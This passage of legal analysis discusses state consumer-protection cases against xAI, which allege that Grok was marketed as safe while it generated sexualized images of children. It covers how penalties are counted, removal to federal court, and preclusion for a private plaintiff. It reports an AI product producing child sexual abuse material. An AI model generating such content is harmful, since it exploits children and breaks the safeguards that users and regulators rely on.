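Under consumer law, the states accuse xAI of presenting Grok as safe, but they also cite its open marketing of "spicy mode". xAI could argue that customers who saw that marketing knew what the product did. The states could reasonably reply that advertising adult content doesn't tell anyone that a tool will also sexualize children. They can also argue that the practice was unfair even if it deceived nobody.

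If New Mexico proved 50 willful violations, one for each of 50 images, the penalty would be $250,000, which is trivial for a company of xAI's size. If the court instead counted one violation for each of 100,000 users who saw a misleading statement, the maximum would be $500 million. These numbers are invented, but they show why the definition of a violation could matter more than the amount per violation. Penalties normally go to the state, so Doe would receive none of that money.

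xAI will find it harder to move these cases to Texas. A state that never accepted the terms of service isn't bound by them, and the Supreme Court applied that principle in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), when it let a federal agency sue despite an employee's arbitration agreement. Companies often move claims under state law to federal court because the two sides are citizens of different states, but a state isn't a citizen for that purpose. The Court also held in *Mississippi v. AU Optronics* (2014) that a state suing alone for its residents hasn't brought a "mass action" that defendants can move to federal court.

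A state's victory over xAI could help Doe in two ways. An order requiring better safeguards might protect her before her own case ends. Some states also let a new plaintiff rely on a factual finding that the defendant contested and lost in an earlier case. Oregon and New Mexico allow this in some circumstances, while Virginia has traditionally required the same parties in both cases. If an Oregon court found that xAI knew Grok was making CSAM by a certain date, Doe could ask the judge in San Jose to treat that fact as established. But companies often settle consumer-protection cases without admitting anything, which would leave her with no finding to use.
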